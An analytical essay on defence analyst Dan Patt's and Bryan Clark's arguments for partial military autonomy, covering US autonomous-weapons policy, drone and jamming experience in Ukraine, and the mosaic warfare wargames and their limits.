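# Dan Patt on military autonomy, uncrewed systems and human control

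## Dan Patt's work and the terms of the autonomy debate

Dan Patt is an American aerospace engineer and defence analyst who writes about how the US military should use uncrewed vehicles, software and artificial intelligence. He is a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, and previously held a senior post at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. He mainly argues, mostly in work with his Hudson colleague Bryan Clark, that useful military autonomy lies between a remote-controlled aircraft and a machine that fights by itself. In this view, people should set the task and its limits, and software should help decide which units carry it out. Uncrewed systems would then work best as parts of a larger force rather than as stand-alone replacements for crewed ones.

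This position is easy to misread because the terms used to debate it ("autonomous", "in the loop", "human control") each have several meanings, and Pentagon officials have publicly misdescribed their own department's policy. This section introduces Patt and then explains the terms.

### Career and interests

According to the Hudson Institute's *Dan Patt* page, Patt earned three degrees in aerospace engineering at the University of Michigan and worked in the car and aerospace industries, partly on robotic and uncrewed systems. At DARPA he was deputy director of the Strategic Technology Office. His portfolio covered command and control, decision aids, communications and networking, surveillance, and electronic warfare, which means detecting, jamming or deceiving an enemy's radio, radar and navigation signals. These are mostly technologies that help vehicles find things and communicate with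 one another, rather than the vehicles themselves, and his later writing has the same emphasis.

He also launched DARPA's work on mosaic warfare, a concept for fighting with many small crewed and uncrewed units that commanders can recombine like tiles. In 2017 he helped the deputy secretary of defense define a modernisation initiative for the 2018 National Defense Strategy.

Outside government, Patt cofounded and ran Vecna Robotics, which makes warehouse robots and "workflow orchestration" software that assigns jobs to people and machines. This resembles mosaic warfare, in which software also matches a mixed fleet of specialized machines to tasks. His commercial experience is good evidence that software can coordinate machines, but much weaker evidence that it can do so against an enemy, because warehouse robots don't have to operate while being jammed or shot at.

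Patt currently supports strategy at STR, a national security technology company, and the automation and technology investment practice of Thomas H. Lee Partners, an investment firm. If the Pentagon took his advice and moved money towards software, networking and uncrewed systems, companies and investors in those fields could expect to gain. These interests don't make his advice wrong, and Hudson discloses both roles, but they are a reason to judge his claims on the evidence rather than on his standing as a former official.

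### The texts, and who wrote what

Three texts carry most of the argument about autonomy:

- **2020:** *Mosaic Warfare*, by Clark, Patt and Harrison Schramm, a study of how AI and autonomous systems could change military decision-making. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defence think tank, published it on 11 February, according to CSBA's *Content by Daniel Patt*.
- **2022:** an article by Clark and Patt on drones in Ukraine, which makes the case for the "messy middle", their name for partly automated systems that act alone for some steps and need an operator for others.
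- **2023:** "Unalone and Unafraid", by Clark and Patt, a Hudson report on fitting uncrewed systems into the existing force.

Clark co-wrote all of them. He directs the Hudson centre where Patt is a fellow, and the two have also written with Nadia Schadlow and Timothy Walton of Hudson and with Arun Seraphin of the National Defense Industrial Association. Joint texts do not show who contributed which argument, so for most of what follows, "Clark and Patt argue" is as precise as the evidence allows. Clark also speaks and writes alone on the same subjects, and the fact that the two usually agree does not justify attributing his remarks to Patt. Mosaic warfare is a partial exception because Patt helped launch it at DARPA before the joint study, though the 2020 version of the idea is the work of three people.

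### Uncrewed, automated, autonomous

An uncrewed system ("unmanned" in older texts) is a vehicle or aircraft with no person aboard, however many people are involved in operating it. A first-person-view drone, for example, is steered by a pilot through its onboard camera. In Ukraine, a typical strike by one such drone involves three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). These include the pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

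An automated function follows a rule set in advance. For example, an automated drone might fly back to its launch point whenever it loses its radio link. Autonomy is a machine's capacity to carry out a function without human intervention, and people usually reserve the word for cases where the machine has to choose among possible actions, such as working out a route to its goal or deciding which of several shapes is a tank. The boundary between automation and autonomy is blurry, and engineers draw it in different places.

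Autonomy belongs to a function at a given moment, and this matters more than the exact boundary. Take the Altius 600, a drone made by the American company Anduril. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes how it divides the work:

| Function | What the Altius can do | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | Fly the mission by itself and coordinate with other drones | Supervises |
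| Searching | Recognise and track possible targets | Supervises |
| Striking | Complete the attack by itself | Makes the final call to engage or abort, by the account Anduril's chief executive gave in 2023 |

Labeling a whole aircraft an "autonomous weapon" would hide differences in which of its functions are autonomous. The Altius is highly autonomous in flying and searching but not in striking, and the limit on striking exists only because Anduril and its customers have chosen to run it that way. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, another American drone, had nearly the opposite arrangement. A person flew the aircraft and selected the target, and the machine took over only for the final dive, which it could finish even after losing its link to the operator.

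Full autonomy does not have to be sophisticated, either. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, detects enemy radar emissions and attacks their source, which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Doing the same against targets that do not broadcast their position is much harder, and it is disputed whether anyone has managed it. Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous weapon, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator. Bondar and Mande call it the closest anyone has come, and say that no country has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy on board. Yet later in the same paper they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The safest reading is that the V2U is meant to find, select and attack targets on its own, but that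 outsiders do not know how well it does so.

### The kill chain and the loop

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. US military doctrine usually lists six steps: find something of interest, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon for it, engage it, and assess the damage. The broader term "effects chain" also includes non-lethal actions such as jamming. One machine may perform every step, or a satellite may find the target, a drone may track it, and a ship may fire at it.

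A person makes a decision somewhere along that chain, and the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe how. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the machine takes it, whereas with a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it. The two can look almost identical when the radio link is clear, with the same operator watching the same screen. The difference shows when the operator is slow, overloaded or cut off, because an in-the-loop weapon then holds its fire while an on-the-loop weapon goes ahead. An enemy who jams the link therefore stops the first from firing but leaves the second to act unsupervised, which is why electronic warfare comes up so often in arguments about autonomy.

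The same weapon can also move between the two arrangements. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose former Pentagon office rewrote the US policy in 2023, gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. Normally a person controls it directly. When there are more incoming missiles than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode, and it engages them faster than any human could. In the last few years, the Navy has used it against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

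Some weapons fit neither description. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) describes a hypothetical air-to-air missile that uses a computer vision algorithm to look for its target after launch and cannot be recalled. A commander authorised the use of force and an operator fired the missile, but after that no one is in or on the loop. He points out that radar-guided missiles already work in much the same way. He argues that the language of loops suggests a continuous supervision that even ordinary weapons lack, and he would stop using it and ask instead which accountable person made an informed decision before the weapon was used. That is reasonable for a missile in flight for a minute or so. It is harder to accept for a drone that searches for hours, because the facts behind the decision have more time to change.

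### What US policy requires

The governing document is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012. The Pentagon updated it on 25 January 2023 but left its core unchanged, according to the department's own news account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon falls between the two and corresponds roughly to a human on the loop.

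The directive's central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human in the loop, and Horowitz reports that the phrase was deliberately left out. It also does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Some types need two extra reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. Non-lethal systems and weapons that defend bases and ships, such as the Phalanx, are exempt from these reviews. The directive does not cover research or prototyping.

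In *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a 2026 article from the Washington news outlet NOTUS, a Defense Department official nonetheless states that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is wrong about the directive's text, but it may be a fair account of practice, since the United States has not acknowledged deploying a fully autonomous offensive weapon. The distinction matters because practice can change without anyone amending the directive.

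The directive does not define an appropriate level of judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version makes clear what the level is or who decides it. The US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness is intentional because the right amount of judgment depends on the setting. This reasoning has some merit, since the open sea holds fewer bystanders than a city street. But the vagueness also means that two officers can read the same rule and reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

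Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The attack starts out as semi-autonomous, because the directive lists a "particular formation" as an example of a target group an operator may select. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks nearby. Allowing it would mean that the machines choose the targets and the commander's approval covers a formation that no longer exists, but forbidding it would make the weapon useless against any enemy who moves.

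Bondar and Mande see a larger gap, because officials tend to apply the definition to the object that explodes, such as a drone or a missile. Software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets to hundreds of drones could soon "select and engage" targets in the directive's sense, even if each drone is simple and only follows commands. Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover that software explicitly. Their point applies directly to Clark and Patt's proposals, in which much of the machine's contribution comes from this kind of coordinating software.

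### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It ordered the secretary of war, the administration's title for the defense secretary, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, and it required a yearly review of the directive. The update must promote the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum also calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. It does not require a human in the loop or mention human judgment. It refers to "appropriate human oversight" only once, in criticizing America's competitors for neglecting it. Nguyen and Horowitz note in an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations that accountability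 for the use of AI stays inside the military chain of command instead of passing to outside regulators.

The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon met it. Press coverage up to early December contains no announcement of a new directive, though the department could have issued one quietly. Until a replacement surfaces, the 2023 text is the one to use.

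Congress may write part of it into law. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would put some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into statute. NOTUS observes that the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve, so an already vague phrase would gain legal force. In late October, Price (2026) reported for NPR in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* that lawmakers were still considering safeguards.

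Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September that he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) obtained an internal memo, dated 30 November, that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo's two signatories wrote that the secretary can delegate the authorities he already has if Congress does not pass legislation.

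## The argument from Ukraine for partial autonomy

In 2022, a few months into Russia's full-scale invasion, Clark and Patt gave two reasons why Ukraine was getting more out of its drones than Russia was, in a *National Interest* article titled *Ukraine Embraces the ‘Messy Middle’ to Win the Drone War*. The first is that Ukraine's foreign-designed drones had radios and sensors that Russian jammers struggled to defeat, while NATO-supplied electronics brought down Russian drones. The second, which they treat as the fundamental one, is that Ukrainian troops embraced new technology and understood autonomy as "a dynamic relationship between operator and machine".

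The argument about autonomy runs as follows:

1. No aircraft is wholly independent. Crewed aircraft rely on outside support and direction, and so do uncrewed ones.
2. What varies is how much intervention an aircraft needs, of what kind, and how often.
3. An aircraft that needs constant, high-quality radio contact is exposed to jamming for its whole flight.
4. An army therefore does best to automate some steps, such as flying the route and searching, and keep the operator for others, such as the attack.

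The opening premise holds if programming and launching a drone count as intervention, but not if only intervention in flight counts. Israel's Harpy, a drone that homes in on radar signals, was a counterexample decades earlier.

The argument has a bigger gap before its conclusion. If radio contact is the weakness, the obvious solution is to remove all of it, including the operator's part in the attack. To argue for only partial autonomy, Clark and Patt must also assume that a person still does something better than the machine at the moment of attack. That was reasonable to believe in 2022, but they don't argue for it. They also don't separate their two explanations, so a reader can't tell how much of Ukraine's success came from good teamwork with machines and how much from good radios.

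### The Orlan-10, the Switchblade and the TB2

The Orlan-10, a small Russian reconnaissance drone, is their example of a machine that troops use as a mere tool. It serves as an extended antenna for the Leer, a ground-based electronic warfare system, and picks up or jams enemy transmissions. The drone is useful in this role only while it is connected, so it needs a good long-distance link, which Ukrainian counter-drone teams can attack.

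Clark and Patt concede that the Orlan-10 was lethal when it guided Russian attacks on possible ambushes, but they criticize it for not enabling the assault on Kyiv. That is a demanding standard for an aircraft that weighs 18 kilograms. Russia still uses it to spot for artillery, according to Molloy (2026), whose study for the Australian Army Research Centre, *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, draws on 38 interviews.

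The Switchblade is an American loitering munition, a drone that flies around until it has a target and then dives into it. According to Clark and Patt, it can fly a planned route and find possible targets on its own, but it needs contact with an operator to attack. Ukrainian troops let it search for armour or artillery over short distances and then directed the strike, which reduced both the amount and the quality of radio contact they needed.

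This is the clearest of the three cases, but its facts are shaky. Just Security describes a division of work in early Switchblade 600s that is almost the reverse of the one Clark and Patt describe, and Clark and Patt don't say which model they mean. *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026) also reports that Ukrainian front-line units at Kramatorsk said the Switchblade was "not up to the job". That is the opinion of a handful of soldiers, unsupported by testing, though the same researchers report similar problems with GPS-guided shells and rockets that could not cope with Russian jamming.

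The TB2, a larger Turkish-built armed drone, comes in through the sinking of the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, in April 2022. Ukraine hit the ship with Neptune missiles. Clark and Patt suggest that one or more TB2s flew planned routes to confuse the ship's air defences, which they could do without constant contact. When a link was available, the Ukrainians could use the drones' sensor data to update the missiles' targeting. If it happened this way, it is a good example of control shifting between operator and machine within one mission. But Clark and Patt are inferring much of it, as their wording shows:

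| Claim in the 2022 article | How firmly Clark and Patt put it |
|---|---|
| Russian troops use drones as tools or extensions of crewed systems | "appear" |
| TB2s helped sink the *Moskva* | "reportedly" |
| TB2s flew planned routes to avoid needing constant contact | "appear" |
| NATO-supplied systems in Ukrainian hands downed dozens of Russian drones | "reportedly" |
| Russia kept its newest large drones away because of communications worries | "likely" |
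| Switchblades search alone but need an operator to attack | No hedge |
| Russian jammers were largely ineffective | No hedge |
| Ukraine was winning the drone war, fundamentally through its approach to technology and autonomy | No hedge |

Most of the hedges apply to the observations, and none to the main conclusions. But a claim that two armies differed in how they understood autonomy can't be more certain than the evidence of how they flew their drones.

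### American systems at the extremes

Clark and Patt then apply the lesson to the Pentagon. They say its drones fall largely into two groups: highly automated aircraft like the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that can fly for a day without intervention, and remotely operated ones like the armed Reaper. They argue that the Navy was struggling to field uncrewed vessels because it was pursuing "what could be an unreasonable degree of independence" from operators. They want designs that fall between high automation and remote operation. Clark made a similar case by himself at an industry event that September, telling developers to give people more ways to interact with their vehicles, as reported in Seapower's *Analyst* (2022).

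The argument about jamming supports the article's criticism of the Reaper but not its criticism of the Global Hawk, which rarely needs its operator and so is rarely exposed to jamming. The objection to the Global Hawk has to be that it is inflexible, a separate argument that the article barely makes. Clark and Patt also don't show that too much independence held the Navy's vessels back, rather than, say, the difficulty of keeping an engine running for weeks with no mechanic aboard.

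### An illustrative sortie

Suppose a drone flies for 20 minutes. If an operator controls it throughout, it needs its radio link for all 20 minutes. If it flies and searches on its own and connects to the operator only for a two-minute strike, it needs the link for 90 percent less time.

A simple example shows Clark and Patt's argument at its strongest. Suppose the enemy has an independent 5 percent chance of jamming the link each minute, and a drone fails if it loses the link when it needs it. The constantly controlled drone, which needs the link for 20 minutes, succeeds about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). The drone that connects only for the strike, which takes two minutes, succeeds about 90 percent of the time (0.95²).

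It depends on jamming being spread evenly, however. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 paper based on dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. The drone in the example crosses 300 metres in 18 seconds, or 1.5 percent of its sortie. But the operator is directing the strike during those seconds, so both drones fail.

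| Illustrative design | Minutes of radio contact | Success against evenly spread jamming | Against a jammer at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator flies throughout | 20 | 36% | Fails |
| Machine searches, operator directs the strike | 2 | 90% | Fails |
| Operator flies and picks the target, machine flies the last kilometre | 19 | 38% | Succeeds |
| Machine searches, operator approves from a distance, machine finishes | 1 | 95% | Succeeds |

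Minutes of contact are therefore a poor measure by themselves. A drone that is in contact with its operator for 19 minutes can outperform one that is in contact for two, if the first can operate without the link near the target.

### Russian jamming after 2022

The article's claim that Russian jammers were "largely ineffective" did not stay true, and even in 2022 it was not true of every drone. Skydio, an American manufacturer, told CSIS that its older X2 drones used fixed frequencies and struggled against Russian jamming from the start of the full-scale war, which damaged the company's reputation with Ukrainian forces.

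The small first-person-view drones that came to dominate the war were vulnerable to jamming too. Before 2024, Schwennesen and colleagues write, Russian troops brought down large numbers of them with portable and trench-based jammers. The control signal is weak by design, and a drone near its target is often closer to the jammer than to its own operator. In spring 2024 Ukrainian programmers distributed custom software for the drones' receivers and flight controllers, which added encryption, frequency changes and back-up receivers. The Russians switched to jamming the video feed, a problem Ukrainian teams have only partly solved. Both sides' drones also use more frequencies than in 2023, when most used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. They now use frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and Molloy finds that jammers along the front can't cover the whole range.

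The effectiveness of Russian jamming helps Clark and Patt's argument, even though it refutes what they wrote about Russian jammers, because it makes their premise about exposure more important. If the jamming had been ineffective, Ukraine would have gained little by reducing radio contact, unless the jamming failed because Ukrainians transmitted so little, which the article doesn't show.

The enemy can also exploit automation, a drawback the 2022 article leaves out. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) interview a Ukrainian officer whose unit faces Russian drones that, when jammed, return to the last place they had a signal. His soldiers switch the jammer on and the drone retreats, then switch it off and the drone comes forward again. They can repeat this until the drone runs out of fuel.

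### Constant control through a cable

An operator can keep constant control of a drone without radio contact, though Clark and Patt treated the two as the same thing. In March 2024 a Ukrainian radio specialist, Serhii Beskrestnov, documented Russian drones connected to their operators by a hair-thin glass fibre, which carries a signal that cannot be jammed. Ukrainian forces replicated the design about a week later, according to Molloy, although one manufacturer says his company had built such a drone in 2022 and found the cable too expensive, at $1,000 for 500 metres.

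*20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic models made up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is only part of Ukraine's forces, but this is a large move back to full human control by people with every reason to choose whatever works. Automation is only one way to avoid radio jamming, and fibre-optic control is another.

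The cable limits how far a drone can fly. Molloy puts the typical range at 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, with later reports of 40 to 50. The spool is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive, and the fibre catches on trees. In the wooded parts of Russia's Kursk region, Russian drones had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. Onboard software is still better for longer flights and heavier loads.

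### Handing over the last stretch

The software that spread most widely steers the drone in the final seconds of its flight. In the systems that CSIS describes, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video feed and locks on. The software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it, even if the pilot loses the link. One Ukrainian company sells a camera and computer board that do this for $50 to $100.

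CSIS reports that this kind of guidance raises the hit rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, so that one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. Those figures come from interviews, some with companies that sell the systems, not from a controlled trial. The gain is smaller for highly skilled pilots, who already hit 30 to 50 percent of the time. The same software would raise their hit rate by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 2.7. Adoption also started small. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built about two million drones of all kinds.

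This is also the messy middle, but here the operator searches and the machine completes the attack, because the jamming is worst at the target. That reverses the roles in Clark and Patt's Switchblade example, where the machine searches and the operator handles the attack.

The original order, in which the drone flies itself first and a human takes over near the target, still works when the jamming is not around the target. Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone must cross a belt of Russian electronic warfare about 60 kilometres deep along the border. It can fly parts of its route by itself, and an operator then mostly steers the final approach by hand, sometimes more than 1,250 kilometres from home. The best division of labour therefore depends on the mission and the enemy, which supports the idea of autonomy as a changing relationship better than anything Clark and Patt could cite in 2022.

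Russia now also uses this method in the Molniya, a foam-and-plywood attack drone that at first reportedly cost about $300. The operator picks the target, and simple machine vision follows a moving shape that stands out from its background, without identifying it as a tank or a tractor. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, finds that every mass-produced version now has basic functions of this kind. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one model in September 2025.

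Russia also did well with drones it used as tools. Its Lancet munitions have hit dozens of Ukrainian artillery pieces. Bondar describes how a reconnaissance drone sends back video, people on the ground choose the target, and the Lancet strikes it. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one supposedly autonomous Lancet attack thought a person was probably steering it to the end.

### Drones without an operator

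In 2025 CSIS wrote that full autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". Ukraine had carried out an assault near Lyptsi in December 2024 entirely with robots and drones, but people steered them remotely. A year later, Bondar judged that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system, the V2U.

The evidence that the V2U flies without an operator is stronger than a manufacturer's claim. Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2Us found none of the communications parts an operator would need, but enough computing power to run recognition software. Bondar also notes that Russia has kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties.

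Clark and Patt's argument left open the option of removing the operator so that a drone needs no radio link, and the V2U does this. An attacker who does so loses accuracy, as strikes on Kyiv show. Beskrestnov, now a presidential adviser, says that the capital has one layer of jamming against satellite navigation and another against radio control. Both work against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones of Iranian design that Russia calls Gerans. Drones with autonomous guidance still get through and hit the city practically "at random", he wrote after an attack on 2 December 2026, in a post that appears in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. The wider attack that day killed at least nine people.

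"Autonomous guidance" can mean two things here. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that some Gerans navigate by comparing the ground with stored map images. A drone can do that while flying to a point that a person chose. Other Russian designs also find, select and strike targets on their own, using computers that cost about $100, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. It isn't clear which kind of drone hit Kyiv.

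If Beskrestnov is right about the randomness, a drone without an operator can get past jamming and still miss its intended target. This gives some support to Clark and Patt's unstated premise that people are worth keeping for the attack. But the reason applies only to attackers who care what the drone hits, and it will weaken as recognition software improves.

### Whether Ukraine was winning

"Winning the drone war" was at most a fair description of the first months, and it did not mean winning on the ground. More than four months into the invasion, Clark's *Uncrewed Airpower Is Ukraine's Path To Long-Term Security*, written without Patt, described Ukraine as "buckling" in the east under more than ten times as much rocket and artillery fire as it was firing itself. In February 2024, *Evolution Not Revolution*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, concluded that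 drones had given neither side a decisive edge, partly because each kept adapting to the other.

Ukraine has since become far stronger in drones. Molloy cites assessments that drones inflict about 80 percent of battlefield casualties, and counts 7,000 Ukrainian long-range launches by March 2026, compared with 110 in January 2024. But Russian drones had made large parts of the front impassable for Ukrainian supply trucks by 2024, and Ukrainian soldiers call small attack drones their biggest threat.

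Neither side has kept a technical lead for long. Russia fielded fibre-optic drones first, and Ukraine had them within about a week. Ukraine was the first to distribute its jam-resistant radio software widely, and Russia recovered copies and began adapting them. Clark and Patt credited Ukraine's success in 2022 mainly to a better understanding of how people and machines should share the work. If they were right, Russia could gain the same understanding, and the Molniya suggests that it did.

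## Where human judgment sits when machines assemble the kill chain

Clark and Patt's examples from Ukraine mostly involve one operator sharing the work with one aircraft. Before the war, in the 2019 article *Decision Maneuver*, they and the operations researcher Harrison Schramm outlined how a commander should direct many small crewed and uncrewed units that can work together in many combinations. People would keep command, meaning the choice of what to do. Software would take over much of control, meaning the staff work of choosing units, planning their movements and supplies, and working out tactics.

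Mosaic warfare aimed to confuse enemy commanders more than to wear down their forces. If American units could quickly form kill chains, break them up and form new ones while jamming and cyber operations hid their actions, the enemy would face more problems than it could solve in time. In *Mosaic Warfare* (2020), Clark, Patt and Schramm turned this outline into a procedure and tried it in three wargames. DARPA paid for this study of its own concept, so the study is not an independent evaluation.

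### Why they want software to do the planning

A force with 10 sensors, 5 radio relays and 10 weapons has 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 possible kill chains if any sensor can pass a target through any relay to any weapon. Ten aircraft that each use only their own sensor and weapon have 10. A planner who spent one minute on each of the 500 would need more than eight hours for a single target. If the force attacks five targets at once, and each attack needs its own sensor, relay and weapon, there are about 110 billion ways to assign the equipment.

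Human staffs cope by ignoring nearly all of these combinations and using the ones they know. Clark and colleagues object that this makes people predictable, especially a junior officer who has lost contact with headquarters and has no planning staff. Software could compare far more combinations. Some of its proposals might look less likely to succeed than standard tactics but work better because the enemy would not expect them. A 2021 opinion article in Breaking Defense calls this advantage "optionality" and argues that a commander with more options will probably choose better and faster. That is true only if something sorts the options first, since having more options alone slows people down.

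The figure of 500 also overstates the force's strength, because some weapons will be out of range and some radios won't work together. More importantly, the chains share parts. An enemy who jams one of the five relays removes 100 chains, and jamming all five removes every chain without touching a sensor or a weapon. Clark and colleagues would use varied radios and pass messages from unit to unit, which in effect adds relays.

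### From the order to the strike

The 2020 procedure divides the work as follows:

| Stage | The commander | The software |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Decides the overall approach, orders specific tasks and estimates the enemy's strength | Receives the order |
| Choosing the pool | Picks which units may take part | Lists the units within radio contact and keeps their number manageable |
| Matching units to tasks | Waits | Asks each unit what it can contribute and simulates combinations |
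| Proposing a plan | Reviews it against the strategy | Offers one or more plans, each with units, tactics and movements |
| Approving | Accepts a plan, or changes the order and runs the software again | Produces new plans if asked |
| Issuing orders | Has the staff send them, at least at first | May later send them itself |

Clark and colleagues compare the matching stage to a ride-hailing app. Units "bid" for a task, and the quality of a bid depends on factors such as how close the unit is, what it carries and its condition. In the wargames, an order also set the task's priority, timing, location and acceptable risk.

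They don't propose a system that decides what needs doing, writes its own orders and approves its own plans, which they call general AI. But the procedure requires no human decision after a person approves the plan, which happens before the units set off.

Under Clark and colleagues' plan for lost communications, each commander would control whichever units he or she can reach. This reverses the usual practice, in which armies choose a chain of command and then try to build a network that supports it. When jamming splits the force, the software divides it into cells, each under its own commander. That commander may be very junior and would rely on the software in place of a staff. The cells exchange data when they can and otherwise use their own sensors and predictive models to estimate what the others are doing.

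In *DoD’s JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command*, Clark and Patt comment on Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort to connect the services' sensors, weapons and commanders. Under mission command, senior leaders state what they want and subordinates decide how to do it. Clark and Patt say officers now treat this as a fallback for when they lose touch with headquarters. They would make it the normal method, with field commanders deciding the exact timing of actions and software proposing tactics. To save time, the software would adapt "playbooks" from earlier real or simulated operations. This is in tension with the goal of being unpredictable, because an enemy may have studied the same operations.

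All of this helps a unit that has lost its headquarters. It does less for a commander who has lost contact with the weapons.

### A strike on an air defence site

In a hypothetical case, a captain orders the suppression of an air defence site that has one radar and four launchers. The software proposes two jamming drones, a decoy and five attack drones, and the captain approves. Ten minutes before the strike, the link drops, and by then two of the launchers have moved.

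The captain has judged that the site is worth attacking and that the plan is acceptable. The software has chosen the units. Whether anyone has judged each target depends on what the attack drones do next:

- If each drone flies to the position of a launcher that the captain picked out beforehand, a person has judged every target, but on old information. Two drones will hit empty ground or whatever has since parked there.
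- If a crewed aircraft is part of the package and can still reach the drones, its pilot can look again.
- If the drones search the area and attack whatever their software recognises as a launcher, no person has judged the particular vehicles they hit. The captain approved only a type of target and a place.

Clark and colleagues describe a procedure that permits all of these. Their discussion of lost links concerns how friendly units predict one another's movements and keep out of one another's way. They expect forces to "operate autonomously once tasked". Units are also supposed to report back if something unexpected appears, but a unit with no link can't report. The procedure therefore identifies who judged the mission but not who judged each target. Clark and Patt's later Switchblade example kept an operator for the attack, but the 2020 procedure doesn't require one.

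The order could close much of this gap by specifying whether each weapon should continue, hold or return if it loses contact. It already sets limits on timing and risk, so the software would need only a small change. The change to the concept would be larger, because an enemy could use jamming to stop any attack for which the commander chose "hold" or "return".

### Three wargames

The wargames were set in 2035. In one, an American task force evacuated civilians and supported the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo. In another, the task force faced a regional power that was attacking US allies. The third and hardest was an attack on a network of radars, air defences and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya, during a wider war across the Indian Ocean.

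Each game compared two teams whose forces had roughly equal total capability. The traditional team commanded the force that current Pentagon plans would produce and planned much as staffs do today. The mosaic team commanded smaller, more specialised units and split into a command cell and three planning cells. A simplified stand-in for the control software offered its planners three plans per turn. Each turn represented two to six hours of fighting. Referees calculated the results with a fixed mathematical model, and the enemy mostly followed a script.

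| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the software's plans | Players accepted most of them | Players who rejected a plan could not write their own |
| Possible kill chains in each force package | In the third game, three-quarters of the mosaic packages scored above three-quarters of the traditional ones | A force in more pieces has more combinations by design |
| Simultaneous actions | More for the mosaic team, by a smaller margin in the third game | The mosaic team had more people |
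| Planning time | Shorter and more consistent for the mosaic team | The traditional team had no similar planning tool |
| Success in the third game | The mosaic team met its objectives after two of three phases, and the traditional team never did | The enemy was scripted |
| Losses in the third game | The mosaic team lost more units, but they cost less than a third as much | The result depends on assumed prices and performance |

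Clark and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They also assumed that engineers had solved the problems of logistics, communications, control software and autonomous vehicles. The games are therefore evidence that the system might be useful, but not that anyone can build it. Because no live opponent took part, the games could not test the central claim that a more complex force confuses enemy commanders.

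The mosaic team differed from its rival in units, software and number of planners. To find out what the software contributed, the designers would have needed a traditional force with the software and a mosaic force without it.

In the third game, the traditional team narrowed the gap in simultaneous actions, largely because its returning players let subordinate crews work out their own tactics. This suggests that delegating to people delivered some of the benefit without new software. But as losses mounted, the team went back to detailed planning, and its fifth turn took so long that it had no time to plan a sixth.

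### Whether approval means anything

Critics of military AI worry that people defer to machine advice, and the wargames offer some evidence that they do. Clark and colleagues set out to show that commanders could learn to trust the software, and they count the players' acceptance of its plans as support. They also report that players tended to accept the proposed units and tactics "without significant question or analysis". Teams focused on each plan's single score, although it did not truly measure what the force could do.

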